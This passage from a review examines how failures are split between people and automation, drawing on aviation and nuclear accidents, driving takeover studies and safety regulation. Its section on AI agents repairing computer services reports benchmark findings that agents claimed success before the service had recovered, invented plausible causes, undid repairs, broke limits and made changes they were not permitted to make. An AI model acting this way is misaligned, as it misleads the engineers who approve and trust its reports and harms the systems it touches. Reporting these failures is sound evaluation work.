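Wickens and colleagues also objected that eight crews might be too few to reveal a difference, and that the experiment could not show a trade-off because it did not measure routine performance. They added that the awareness questionnaire asked operators which plant readings were important, not what the readings were. The operators also reported more trouble staying in the loop as automation increased, and Wickens and colleagues thought this deserved more weight.

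Jamieson and Skraaning responded to the criticism about sample size by adding data from two more scenarios in the same series of experiments. They calculated that the larger set had a 94% chance of detecting an effect, but they still detected none on response time (*p* = 0.78) or performance (*p* = 0.70). That chance depends on the size of the effect, so they could have missed a small one. They gave the operators' opinions less weight because unfamiliarity with the new system could also explain them.

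Other nuclear research at least partly supports the lumberjack effect. Tao compared paper, electronic and computer-based emergency procedures. With more automation, operators performed better and had less mental work, but their awareness declined. The two nuclear studies differ on awareness, perhaps because they measured it differently. Neither gives much reason to think that an automated procedure system harms a crew's response to a broken valve. Jamieson and Skraaning's experiment did not test what a crew would do if the system's instructions were to open the wrong valve.

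### What counts as an automation failure?

One complication in the nuclear experiment is that the automated procedure could not continue while the valve was stuck, because the conditions for its next step were not met. The crew therefore faced both a system failure and an aid that had stopped helping, although the aid itself was not broken.

In *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), which drew fifteen commentaries, Skraaning and Jamieson proposed three main kinds of automation failure. An elementary failure is an isolated fault, such as a programming error or a loss of power. In a systemic failure, the automation may work as designed but act on bad data from another part of the system, as MCAS did. The third kind is a breakdown between the person and the machine, for example when the automation changes mode without making the change clear.

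Most experiments use simple failures, in which an aid suddenly stops or gives a wrong answer for no reason the participant could discover. Operators in real plants can sometimes anticipate a failure from the circumstances, but they may also face failures with many contradictory symptoms. The experimental results may not carry over to either case.

van Paassen, Landman and colleagues (2024), in *Framing Automation and Human Error*, argue that for operators it hardly matters which component broke. Any loss of support from the automation is a failure of the automation to them. They also explain why a person may see through an error that a machine cannot. On the 737 MAX flights, the sensor showed a dangerously steep angle while the aircraft accelerated and climbed normally. Someone who could see that reading and knew how aircraft fly would conclude that the sensor was wrong. The pilots' instruments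 did not show it.

Endsley accepted the stuck valve as a realistic automation failure but agreed with the other objections to the nuclear experiment. She added that the crews faced a stuck valve in every scenario, so it could hardly have surprised them after the first. She also classified 26 aircraft accidents and incidents from Gawron's review and attributed 58% of them to operators being out of the loop.

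In their rejoinder, Skraaning and Jamieson said that the crews had not simply learned the answer. Some never found the right valve, and others used it late or forgot it in a later scenario. Crews also had to deal with several problems at once, contrary to Endsley's suggestion that they had no competing tasks. This is a good answer to the charge that the task was too easy, but it doesn't fully remove the worry about surprise, because a crew can expect trouble without knowing the solution.

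The accident list shows that experienced professionals, not just students in laboratories, sometimes lose track of what automated systems are doing. But it can't show whether more automation makes a bad takeover more likely, because it leaves out the flights on which a crew took over successfully and those on which automation prevented an accident.

Some commentators doubted that researchers need a single definition of "automation failure". Chiou (2024), in *Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, points out that the label can influence who gets blamed after an accident. "Automation failure" directs attention to the technology and "human performance" directs it to the operator, but neither directs it to the organisation that put them together.

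People may also respond differently to a failure when they think a teammate is an AI. Cooke's *Expanding Human Response to Automation Failures to Sociotechnical Systems* describes an experiment in which teams of three controlled a simulated drone. When a display failed, the team members worked around it by telling each other the missing information. One member of each team was presented as an AI but was actually a person working for the researchers. When this member failed to understand a request, the others kept repeating the request or gave up on the target. Some thought they must be at fault because the AI ought to know better.

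### How long drivers need to take back control

Researchers have measured takeover time most often in cars. In a typical experiment, a simulated car drives itself and then signals the driver to take over, and researchers measure how long the driver takes to start steering or braking. *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies and found an average of a little under three seconds.

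Drivers responded faster when the situation was urgent, when the request to take over included a sound or vibration, and when they were not holding a phone or tablet. They were also faster if they had already handled a takeover in the same experiment. A driver on a real road may not have had to take over for months, so real response times are probably somewhat longer than those measured in the laboratory.

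Eriksson and Stanton (2017) studied non-emergency takeovers in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*. Their 26 drivers travelled at 70 mph in a simulator, sometimes while reading a magazine.

| Condition | Typical (median) time | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Watching the road | About 4.5 seconds | 1.9–25.7 seconds |
| Reading | About 6 seconds | 3.2–21.0 seconds |

At 70 mph, a car travels about 190 metres in six seconds and 800 metres in 25.7 seconds. These drivers were under no time pressure, so the longest times show how long people may choose to take, not how fast they could have responded. But a designer who plans for the average driver will give the slower half too little time, and some drivers in this experiment took much longer than average.

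In *"Take Over!" How Long Does It Take to Get the Driver Back into the Loop?*, Gold and colleagues (2013) found that drivers with five seconds' warning of an obstacle reacted sooner than drivers with seven, but generally made worse decisions. Regaining full control also takes longer than getting hands back on the wheel. In *Transition to Manual*, a simulator study by Merat and colleagues (2014), drivers needed about 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again. A person is therefore of little use as a backup for a hazard two seconds away, and even the ten seconds that some rules allow may be too short for a full recovery.

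These figures also apply only if the car asks the driver to take over. If the automation does not detect that it has reached its limit, the driver must notice the problem first, as the students had to when their collision alert failed. They braked a full second later than they would have without an alert. Most of the driving research covers a narrow set of failures. Kanaan and Donmez, in another commentary in the 2024 exchange, classified 93 failures from published driving experiments and found only two studies that used a systemic failure, such as the bad sensor data that misled MCAS.

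### Air France Flight 447

A takeover can go wrong even when the crew notices the problem at once. On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, cruising at 35,000 feet over the Atlantic. Two co-pilots were in the cockpit while the captain rested. According to the 2012 final report of the French accident investigator, the BEA, ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The autopilot disconnected, as it was designed to do when speed readings become unreliable, and then the automatic thrust control disconnected too. One of the co-pilots took manual control within seconds.

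The aircraft was still flying normally, and the blockage lasted less than a minute. Keeping the nose angle and engine power roughly the same would have been enough. Instead, the co-pilot pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled, and the stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds. Recovering from a stall requires lowering the nose, but the co-pilot mostly kept pulling back. The captain returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected. Less than three minutes later, the aircraft hit the sea, killing all 228 people on board.

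The crew had little help diagnosing the problem. The probes supplied both the autopilot and the pilots' speed displays, so the same ice disconnected the autopilot and removed some of the information the pilots needed to fly without it. The computers also dropped the protection that normally stops an A330 from stalling. Later, when the measured speed became extremely low, they rejected the angle-of-attack readings as invalid, and the stall warning stopped. When the co-pilot lowered the nose, which was the right action, the readings became valid again and the warning came back, and raising the nose silenced it.

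The crew detected the disconnection immediately, so poor vigilance doesn't explain this accident. Lost awareness and lack of practice explain it better. The BEA found that the co-pilots had received no training in flying by hand at high altitude, or in the procedure for unreliable speed readings there. Airliners normally cruise on autopilot, so ordinary flights would not have given them that practice either. Bainbridge predicted something very close to this, that the hardest job would go to people who had almost never done the easy version of it.

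Other A330 and A340 crews had lost their speed readings in cruise and kept control, so the accident does not show that such takeovers usually fail. Lack of time was not the main problem either, at least at first. The crew had more time than the pilots in the takeoff example but did not work out what was happening.

### When an aid gets worse without warning

The autopilot on Flight 447 gave a warning when it stopped working. But a detector whose sensor slowly wears out, or whose software no longer suits the conditions, may keep running and make more errors without warning, so the person can discover the problem only by noticing the errors.

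*Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids* reanalyses a 2026 experiment by Tan and colleagues on whether people notice when an automated aid becomes less reliable. Sixty participants worked with an aid that was initially right either 75% or 90% of the time. Its reliability then stayed the same or fell by 5% or 10%, and its errors were either false alarms or misses. The analysis estimated how far reliability would have to fall for half of the participants to report a failure within 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100 trials.

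People were more likely to report a failure when the aid's performance had dropped further and when they had watched it for longer. Even after 80 or 100 trials, though, it took a larger drop for the chance of a report to reach 50% if the aid had started at 90% than if it had started at 75%. A good record apparently made people slower to conclude that the aid had got worse.

If the losses are in percentage points, an ideal observer would show the opposite result, finding the better aid's decline easier to spot. A drop from 90% to 80% correct raises the expected number of errors in 100 trials from 10 to 20, which is 3.3 standard deviations above the usual number. A drop from 75% to 65% raises it from 25 to 35, which is only 2.3 standard deviations above.

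But the participants with the better aid may not have been worse judges. An aid that is wrong a quarter of the time produces runs of errors by chance, and some people will mistake these for a decline. Such false reports make the halfway mark easier to reach. With the 90% aid, reports also rose more steeply with the size of the loss, which suggests that they depended more on whether the aid had really changed.

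Operators who deal with rare failures have far less evidence about the machine's errors than these participants, who could see errors every few trials. In the worked example, a failure occurs on 1 occasion in 1,000. If the machine's false alarm rate rose from 5% to 15%, the operator would soon notice the roughly 1,000 extra alarms in every 10,000 occasions. If its miss rate rose from 2% to 12%, there would be one extra missed failure in the same period, which the operator could easily attribute to bad luck or never learn of.

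Deliberately making the automation fail more often might keep operators alert, but Bainbridge advised against it because operators would stop trusting the system. Technicians can instead take a detector out of service and feed it simulated failures. About a hundred of these should be enough to reveal a rise in its miss rate from 2% to 12%.

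## Are people better at failures that leave time to think?

The common rule of thumb is to leave urgent failures to automation and most others to people. This assumes that people do well when they have time to use their judgment. The crew of Air France Flight 447 had more than four minutes after the autopilot disconnected and never worked out what was wrong, but that is still a short time to diagnose a problem in a falling aircraft. Many failures in power stations, factories and computer services leave people a quarter of an hour to respond, and some leave a whole day.

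### Why people might do better

The main argument for people is that designers can program responses only to failures that somebody has foreseen, but a person can reason about a new one. Software can also learn from past failures, but only where enough similar ones exist. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (2026) contrasts cloud computing with self-driving haulage trucks. Someone investigating a cloud outage can query the live system and look up thousands of similar outages. A truck failure leaves only a recording of one drive, and such failures are too rare and varied to diagnose from old reports.

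People can also weigh conflicting evidence. A pilot, for example, might notice that an aircraft is accelerating and climbing despite a stall warning. People can sometimes prevent a needless shutdown because they know something that no sensor measures, such as that a technician replaced a part the day before.

These arguments describe what a capable person could do with the right information. Operators don't always have that information, and extra time doesn't guarantee that they will look for it.

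### Experiments with slower failures

In *Automated fault-management in a simulated spaceflight micro-world*, Lorenz, Di Nocera and colleagues (2002) asked people to run a simulated system that controls the air in a spacecraft. Software gave them one of three levels of help with faults.

| Level of automation | What the software did |
|---|---|
| Low | Guided the operator through finding the fault |
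| Medium | Diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair |
| High | Diagnosed the fault and carried out the repair, subject to the operator's approval or veto |

While the software worked, it made diagnoses faster and more accurate and reduced the operators' workload. In a tenth of the trials it failed completely, so the operators had to find the fault without it. Their fault identification then slowed more at the medium level of automation than at the high level, although the lumberjack effect predicts that operators at the high level would suffer most. Lorenz and colleagues' explanation is that operators at the high level had spent more time examining faults while the software worked, because they didn't have to carry out repairs.

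This suggests that a person's time is better spent on diagnosis than on carrying out a repair the software has already chosen. But a complete breakdown of the software is easy to notice, so the result may not hold for software that keeps running and gives a wrong diagnosis.

In *Managing the unexpected*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025) studied how people respond to alarms in a simulated formaldehyde plant. They analysed data from 87 participants, mostly chemical engineering students, who each faced three failures. In the hardest one, a cooling fault threatened to overheat the reactor while many alarms sounded. The participant had to keep the temperature down for 18 minutes until a colleague out in the plant repaired the cooling.

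The amount of help increased from the first of four groups to the last. The researchers used two statistical models to estimate each group's chance of success, with these results for the hardest failure.

| Help available | Bayesian network | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary alarms, paper procedures | 22% | 31% |
| Prioritised alarms added | 52% | 38% |
| Procedures on screen as well | 36% | 43% |
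| Advice from an AI system as well | 31% | 45% |

The operator has a better than even chance in only one of the eight estimates, although 18 minutes is several hundred times longer than a pilot has near V1. In the easiest failure, every group had at least a 94% chance of success.

The two models give different results on whether the AI advice helped in the hardest case. The logistic regression treats the amount of help as a number from 1 to 4, so it tends to show a steady trend whether or not there is one. The Bayesian network can treat each group separately, but each group had only 21 to 23 people. A direct comparison of the groups showed no significant difference in errors between people with and without the AI advice. In the two easier failures, the advice clearly helped people recover faster.

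Amazu and colleagues also tested whether operators' behaviour could predict their errors. The better model classified 89.5% of cases correctly, compared with about 72% for always predicting success. The number of alarms was the best predictor, but operators' own mistakes cause some of the alarms, and the researchers counted alarms over the whole scenario. It is therefore not yet clear that the model could warn operators early enough to help. Initial reaction time did not help to predict errors, which fits the idea that slower failures depend more on judgment than on speed. The study did not test an automatic system handling the failures alone, so we don't know whether one would have done better than the students.

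### Three Mile Island and United Airlines Flight 232

On 28 March 1979, the pumps feeding water to the steam generators stopped at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The reactor shut itself down within seconds. A relief valve opened as designed to reduce the pressure, but then stuck open and let cooling water escape. The valve's light on the control panel went out, so the operators believed that the valve had closed, but this meant only that the electrical signal to open it had stopped.

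About two minutes after the pumps failed, emergency pumps automatically started adding water. Within a few more minutes the operators had stopped one of them and sharply reduced the flow from the other. They did this because the water level was rising in the pressuriser, a tank that controls the pressure in the cooling system, and they had been trained never to let it fill up. The leak was at the top of this tank, so its level rose even though the reactor was losing water. No instrument showed the level in the reactor itself, and more than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes.

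The leak continued for over two hours, until a supervisor arriving for the next shift suspected the relief valve and closed a second valve behind it. By then the core was severely damaged, and about half of it melted. The presidential commission that investigated concluded that the accident would have been fairly insignificant if the operators had left the emergency cooling on.

At Three Mile Island the automatic system gave the right response, and people with time to think reversed it. The operators had settled on an explanation that matched the gauge they trusted most, and they kept to it even with more time. The person who found the leak was new to the problem. This suggests that for slow failures it may be worth calling in someone who has not yet formed a view.

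A similar failure had occurred eighteen months before Three Mile Island, when a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. The operators there also cut back the emergency cooling, but they found the open valve after about 20 minutes, and the reactor, which was running at low power, was not damaged. The same company had built both reactors, but a warning about the operators' mistake never reached the crew at Three Mile Island.

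United Airlines Flight 232 is a strong case for people. On 19 July 1989, the tail engine of a DC-10 broke apart between Denver and Chicago, and the fragments cut the lines of all three hydraulic systems. The pilots could no longer move the rudder, elevators or ailerons, which steer an aircraft. The designers had considered this so unlikely that no procedure existed for it, and the airline's maintenance staff had nothing to suggest over the radio.

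The crew found that they could steer roughly by giving one wing engine more power than the other, and raise or lower the nose by changing the power of both. A training pilot travelling as a passenger came to the cockpit and worked the throttles. They flew like this for about 44 minutes and reached the runway at Sioux City, Iowa, where the aircraft broke up on landing. Of the 296 people on board, 184 survived. Other pilots tried the same thing in a simulator, and the investigators concluded that airlines could not usefully train crews to land an aircraft in this state.

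No automatic system of the time could have done what this crew did. But once people knew that engine power alone could steer an airliner, engineers could write software to do it. In 1995 NASA landed an MD-11, a similar aircraft, with a computer adjusting the engines to follow the pilot's instructions. The crew's advantage was that they could deal with the failure the first time it happened. Famous rescues are also a poor guide to how often crews succeed, because people remember them for being unusual.

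### On-call staff in a gravitational-wave search

Computer services are a good place to test the rule because they fail often, many of the failures leave minutes or hours to respond, and software can both detect the faults and repair them.

People have caused many of these failures. Haubert's *Threats of Human Error in a High-Performance Storage System* describes a 2003 survey of large internet services by Oppenheimer, which found that operator error caused at least 19% of failures and that such errors took longer to detect and correct. Haubert also warns that automation can hide errors. A scheduled backup may appear to run correctly every night while the tape records nothing, and nobody finds out until they need the data.

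*GstLAL O4 Online Results* (Adhicary, Baral and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail how automation and on-call staff divided the work of running software that searched for gravitational waves, the ripples in space produced when black holes or neutron stars merge. The software ran through an observing campaign from May 2023 to November 2025. It had to work day and night because astronomers want to point telescopes at a merger quickly.

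| Automation | On-call staff |
|---|---|
| Found possible signals and reported them | Checked the significant ones and advised on withdrawing them |
| Scanned the logs every day for failures that had raised no alert | Diagnosed unfamiliar failures |
| Reported stalled programs and unavailable computers | Decided how serious each problem was and what to do |
| Shut the search down before weekly maintenance | Coordinated repairs that involved several teams |

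The software typically reported a possible signal within 16 seconds, and the first public notice followed about 30 seconds after the event. Experts reviewed the signal afterwards. Over the whole campaign, they accepted 254 of the 271 significant candidates from all the search programs. This is close to level 7 on the automation scale, where the machine acts and then tells a person. That level suits the task because astronomers can withdraw a false alarm, though it wastes some telescope time.

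People used knowledge from outside the system to reject candidates. For one candidate, the signal was five times stronger in one detector than the other and resembled noise that specialists had seen before. For others, people who knew the detectors reported that the data were poor at that moment.

The staff also had problems that the rule of thumb ignores. Night-time alerts tired them, they judged the seriousness of similar faults differently, and they often relied on knowledge that nobody had written down. How long a diagnosis took therefore depended on who was on shift. The team responded by moving work to the monitoring program, Sherlog, which developers could program to recognise a new kind of failure once somebody had diagnosed it. Adhicary and colleagues still consider expert judgment essential, but they plan an AI assistant that could interpret failures nobody has programmed it to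 recognise. The analysis was running about 98% of the time during the campaign, but the team didn't compare this division of work with any other.

### AI agents that repair computer services

An AI agent is a language model that can run commands, read the results and decide what to do next. Researchers test these agents by planting faults in working copies of online services. The first such tests, in 2025, were fairly lenient. ITBench, for example, counted a failure as repaired when its alert cleared, even though the fault could remain.

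The tests from 2026 are harder, and the newer ones check whether a repair lasts. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) gave agents an hour to repair each of 20 failures in realistic business software. An agent passed only if the service ran normally for three minutes under continuing traffic, the repair still worked after a restart or a repeat of the trigger, and the agent had left unrelated settings and data alone. The best configuration, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, passed 64.3% of the time.

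Models have also improved quickly on the same tasks. Averaged over all its settings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passed 59% of attempts, against 37% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 passed 54%, against 36% for Claude Opus 5.

Agents often had less trouble finding the right repair than completing the recovery. They typically took their first correct step after 3.3 minutes. In 1,638 of the attempts they carried out every step of the reference repair, but 41% of these attempts still failed. In about half of those failures, the agent declared the work finished before the service had recovered, for example while a backlog was still clearing. In most of the others, it failed a safety check, usually because it kept making changes and undid its own repair or broke a limit.

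Across eight AI models, moving from the lowest to the highest reasoning setting raised the pass rate only from 39% to 44%, which could be chance, and more than doubled the cost. More deliberation didn't correct a mistaken belief about the state of the system, just as it didn't for the crew at Three Mile Island.

*Can LLMs Really Recover Microservice Failures?* (Qi, Luan and colleagues, 2026) found the same gap between diagnosis and repair in tests on 302 failures in an online shop. The strongest language models, which could look up reference material, named the faulty service at least 91% of the time but chose a valid repair only 37–60% of the time. For instance, some restarted a service that could not find another service's network address, instead of fixing the address lookup.

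In about 30% of cases in *Cloud-OpsBench*, by Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5 named the right cause without collecting the evidence to confirm it. The models in *CloudIR-Bench* (2026) often invented plausible causes when incident reports contained little detail. This matters when an engineer must approve each repair, because a wrong explanation may sound as convincing as a right one.

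Agents also do worse on less familiar kinds of failure, which supports one of the arguments for having people respond. Clark, Su and colleagues (2026) found in *SREGym* that the best agents repaired 78.5% of failures overall, but success fell by up to 40% when the cause was outside the application, such as in the operating system or the hardware. When several faults occurred together, agents tended to find one and stop.

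Language models don't do best when time is short, although the rule of thumb suggests that machines should. Tian, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *SRE-Marathon*, planted about 60 faults in an hour and removed each after 4 to 12 minutes, with about six active at once. The best agent scored 41.3 out of 100, and agents almost never finished a repair in time. An agent could score 67 by grouping the alerts and locating the causes of every fault, without repairing anything. The researchers did not test the strongest models, but an agent that needs several minutes to investigate is slow compared with an automatic brake.

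Few studies compare automated systems with engineers. *DBA-Bench* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) does so on 106 database failures. Human database administrators safely repaired 93.4% of them, while the best automated system safely repaired 17.9%. Across all automated runs, agents restored the database in 19.6% of cases, but safely in only 12.4%. These results date from July, and newer models have since overtaken GPT-5.5, which two of the agents used.

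*DiagDBench* (Zhao, Kang and colleagues, November 2026), a newer database test, has no such human comparison. An agent using GPT-6 Astra scored 56.24 out of 100, and most others scored below 45. The score combines the database's performance after the repair with the quality of the agent's written report, so it is not a success rate and can't be compared directly with the administrators' 93.4%. Zhao and colleagues chose cases that an earlier agent had found difficult, so agents would probably do better on everyday failures.

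### A default, a finding or a claim that is expiring?

In aircraft, reactors and factories, designers leave most other failures to people mainly because nobody has built a system that handles them. Few studies have compared people with automatic systems on these failures, and the evidence on people alone is mixed. The crew of Flight 232 solved an unprecedented failure, but operators at Three Mile Island misread a less unusual one for over two hours, and people usually failed the hardest task in the simulated chemical plant. Time to think is not enough if the instruments are misleading or there are too many alarms to follow.

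In July 2026, the evidence showed that people were better than agents at database repair, with a gap between 93% and 18% that is too large to dismiss. This advantage may not last, because the newest models improved so much on their predecessors in the tests by Fu and colleagues. The case for people has already weakened for diagnosis, where agents often identify the faulty part. It is stronger for judging whether a repair is safe and whether it has worked.

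These tests can't show how well an agent would handle a truly new failure, because the researchers planted every fault and so had thought of each one in advance. An agent that passed all of them might still do badly on a failure like Flight 232's, as might most engineers.

An operator can use both by letting an agent try first and hand over to an engineer if it fails. The figures from Fu and colleagues allow a rough estimate of when this is worthwhile. GPT-6 Astra passed 59% of attempts, and about a tenth of its failures, or 4% of all attempts, involved a change it had no permission to make. Counting only these two outcomes, letting it try first is worthwhile if the harm from such a change is less than about 14 times the benefit of a successful repair. Restarting the wrong service might fall below that limit, while deleting customer records would far exceed it. The estimate leaves out the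 time lost in other failed attempts and the effort of checking the agent's work, which is substantial when agents often report success too early.

The administrators' 93% also comes from people who repair databases as part of their job. If agents handle the ordinary failures, engineers will get less practice for the difficult ones, which is the problem Bainbridge described in industrial plants.

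## How do industries and regulators divide the work?

Few studies compare people with machines on the same failures, but regulators and engineers still have to decide who responds. Some let a safety plan count on a person only if a set minimum amount of time is available for the response.

### Nuclear power

When pressure, temperature or power passes a set limit, a reactor's protection system drops control rods into the core to stop the nuclear reaction. Emergency pumps start if the reactor is losing water. At Three Mile Island both systems operated automatically. A needless shutdown interrupts electricity production but leaves the reactor in a safe state, so designers can accept some false alarms.

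Many nuclear regulators expect a plant to stay safe for about 30 minutes without any action by its operators. *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), a guide for inspectors at Britain's nuclear regulator, ONR, applies this to faults that develop in less than about half an hour. The association of western European regulators uses the same figure. The International Atomic Energy Agency suggests 30 minutes for actions in the control room and 60 for those elsewhere in the plant.

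The European association counts the period from the event that starts the trouble, while ONR counts it from the moment the operators can see that a safety system is needed. If an alarm sounds five minutes after a pipe breaks, ONR's period ends five minutes later than the European one.

Suppose operators need 12 minutes to understand a fault and 15 minutes to open the right valves. Under the British approach, the plant's owner can't assume that they start opening valves before minute 30, so the automatic systems must keep the plant safe until at least minute 45. If understanding the fault takes 40 minutes, the automatic systems must do so until at least minute 55.

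Operators may act sooner, for example by starting a pump that failed to start. But the design should prevent them from switching off a safety system that is responding correctly, as the crew at Three Mile Island did.

ONR acknowledges that the 30-minute figure does not come from a systematic analysis of how long operators need. The figure is meant to make designers install large enough safety systems. ONR assumes that people are most likely to make mistakes just after a fault begins, when they face stress and many alarms at once. It also warns that the time available may not be the biggest influence on how well operators perform.

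The rule has several exceptions. The owner of an existing plant may rely on operators acting sooner after showing that automation is not reasonably practicable and that the operators have time to spare. Owners of simpler facilities can argue for a shorter period. ONR's example is a crane driver, who is already at the controls, gets a clear signal and always has the same response, which is to stop. The rule also doesn't cover severe accidents, which are worse than the plant's design allows for, though ONR treats claims that people will act quickly in them with considerable caution.

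The United States considered a general time rule and decided against it. NRC's *Item B-17* gives the regulator's 1982 estimate of what more automation would achieve. The estimate assumed that automatic controls fail on about 1 in 10,000 occasions, while trained operators fail on 1 in 100 when they must act quickly under stress and 1 in 1,000 when they have more time. On these assumptions, extra time cuts the advantage of automatic controls from a hundredfold to tenfold.

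About 64% of the estimated benefit came from automating slower actions, which the rule of thumb would leave to people. Operators were already taking only a tenth of the urgent actions, compared with half of the slower ones, so automating the urgent ones offered less benefit. These figures count failures to act but not unnecessary automatic actions. The NRC also thought a more careful analysis could change the balance of benefit and cost by a factor of 10 to 100 in either direction.

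In 1995 NRC staff proposed settling the question by adopting an industry standard on operator response times. According to the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Proposed Resolution of Generic Issue B-17* (2000), the regulator's outside advisers objected because they could not review the standard's technical basis. An early report for the NRC had already noted that the people drafting the standard knew they lacked adequate data. The NRC closed the issue in 2000 with no new requirement, arguing that better training, clearer emergency procedures and safety studies of each plant had dealt with the concern.

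American plants can therefore rely on faster human action if they can justify it. The NRC's *Information Notice No. 97-78* (1997) alerted plants to a recent increase in changes that replaced automatic actions with operator actions. The current version of the industry standard, the American Nuclear Society's *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2024), sets out methods for calculating and validating the time needed for each action. This takes more work than applying a fixed 30-minute rule, but it requires the owner to check whether the crew can do the job in time.

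### Chemical plants and refineries

Process engineers use several layers of protection and multiply the risk reduction from each. Suppose a vessel would burst once every 10 years without protection, and the company will accept one burst every 10,000 years. The company needs to reduce the risk by a factor of 1,000. If an operator responding to an alarm provides a factor of 10, an automatic shutdown has to provide the remaining factor of 100.

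Companies usually assume that a human response to an ordinary alarm fails one time in ten, so they credit it with reducing risk by a factor of 10. Under the international standard IEC 61511, they can credit automatic shutdown systems with factors from 10 to 10,000 or more, depending on how reliable the systems' design and testing make them. Companies can multiply these factors only if the protections fail independently, so they can't do this for an alarm and a shutdown system that use the same sensor.

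The Center for Chemical Process Safety, an American industry body, published a guidebook on this method in 2001. It suggests the factor of 10 for a simple, well-documented action, whether the operator has 10 minutes or 40. The center's later guidance allows a factor of 100 only in special cases, such as when the operator has more than 24 hours and several indicators of the problem. These are cautious round numbers, and the part that reflects human performance relies heavily on expert judgment.

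An operator also needs few enough alarms to respond to each one. The best-known guide, from EEMUA, an association of companies that own industrial plants, treats an average of one alarm every 10 minutes as very likely to be acceptable and more than one a minute as very likely to be unacceptable. After a major upset, an operator should get no more than about 10 alarms in the first 10 minutes. A single detector like the machine in the worked example, checking once a minute, would raise 72 false alarms a day, half of the 144 that an average of one every 10 minutes allows.

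Accidents helped to produce these limits. In 1994 two operators at Texaco's refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, faced 275 alarms in the 11 minutes before an explosion. EEMUA's figures are sensible targets based on surveys of working plants and engineers' judgment, but nobody has shown that operators' performance collapses at a particular alarm rate.

### Air traffic control and air taxis

*The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998) bases its recommendations on risk instead of time. A panel led by Wickens wrote it for the US National Research Council, which advises the government on science. The panel favoured high levels of automation for gathering and presenting information, and accepted highly automated decisions for tasks with little uncertainty or risk. For riskier tasks, it recommended that the computer do no more than suggest a preferred action, which is level 4 on the scale described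 earlier.

The panel was concerned that air traffic controllers might not recover in time when automation fails. Automation that lets controllers handle more aircraft, closer together, leaves less time to prevent a collision if it fails. Controllers who have not been actively involved may also need more time to take over. Controllers had little automation of this kind in 1998, so the panel relied largely on experience from cockpits and on laboratory research.

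In air taxis, small electric aircraft that take off and land vertically, decisions are moving from the pilot to the machine. In the NASA paper *Enabling Novel Collaborative Control Paradigms between Humans and Machines* (2025), Neogi, Graydon and colleagues point out that American rules for certifying aircraft still implicitly assume a traditional pilot who uses the aircraft as a tool. For example, the rules require designers of large airliners to make the equipment predictable and let the crew intervene.

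A manufacturer also has to state how it expects the crew to respond to each failure, as Boeing did for the 737 MAX. After the two crashes, regulators asked industry committees to improve this part of safety assessment. Neogi and colleagues write that there is still no well-established industry document on how to validate these assumptions. The gap is more serious for air taxis, because nobody has decades of experience with how their pilots behave.

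Neogi and colleagues expect these aircraft to keep relying on people to handle unforeseen failures. They cite a study of major incidents in which pilots prevented a possible catastrophe. Equipment malfunctions were a threat in 55% of the incidents, and in over 45% of those cases the crew had no checklist or set procedure. Pilots can therefore sometimes cope without instructions, but the figures leave out the crews who failed.

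Amy Pritchett, an aerospace engineer at Penn State, said in a talk reported by Aerospace America (2026) that FAA rules let a pilot delegate authority to automation but not responsibility for a safe flight. She wants automation that detects its own limits and signals for help. That would give the pilot more time, but only for failures the automation can detect.

### Cars that hand back control

UN Regulation No. 157, adopted in 2020, covers cars that can drive themselves in a motorway lane without the driver watching the road. It originally allowed speeds up to 60 km/h and has allowed up to 130 km/h since 2023. Countries choose whether to apply it, and the United States does not.

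When the system can't continue, it asks the driver to take over, and it must make the request more insistent within four seconds. If the driver still doesn't respond, the car stops by itself with its hazard lights on, normally braking at no more than 4 metres per second squared. It generally has to wait at least 10 seconds after the request before it begins to stop, but it may begin at once if the car or its driving system has a severe fault.

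A car that kept going at 130 km/h for the full 10 seconds and then braked at the limit would travel about 520 metres and take 19 seconds to stop, so the system has to keep driving safely for some time after it asks for help. Stopping in a motorway lane is also dangerous, although less so than carrying on with nobody in control.

The takeover experiments showed that ten seconds is too short for some drivers to take control. The rule allows for this by requiring the car to stop if the driver hasn't taken over. If a collision is imminent, the car must brake or steer by itself.

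### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, imposes extra requirements on "high-risk" systems, which include safety components in electricity, gas and water supply. *Article 14*, reproduced on the European Commission's website, requires that people be able to oversee such a system effectively while it is in use. They must be able to understand its limits, notice malfunctions, override its output, stop it in a safe state, and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

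None of this applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk rules in July 2026, partly because the technical standards were late. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Most systems already on the market by then will be exempt unless their design changes significantly. The requirement won't apply directly to aircraft or machinery, but aviation regulators must take it into account in their own rules, and the Commission must write equivalent requirements into the machinery rules.

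Article 14 of the EU AI Act sets no minimum response time and makes no exception for failures that happen too fast for a person to handle. It requires oversight to be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use", which leaves room for automatic action. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) argues that an overseer need not be involved in every decision. On this reading, a system could respond to an urgent failure on its own while a person supervises it and can intervene.

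Oversight may still not be effective if the person can't intervene in time. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) lists what should happen when effective oversight is infeasible as one of the questions that need answers. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues that Article 14 assumes a kind of control that is hard to establish over AI agents in practice. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) proposes adding oversight in advance if intervention alone is not effective enough.

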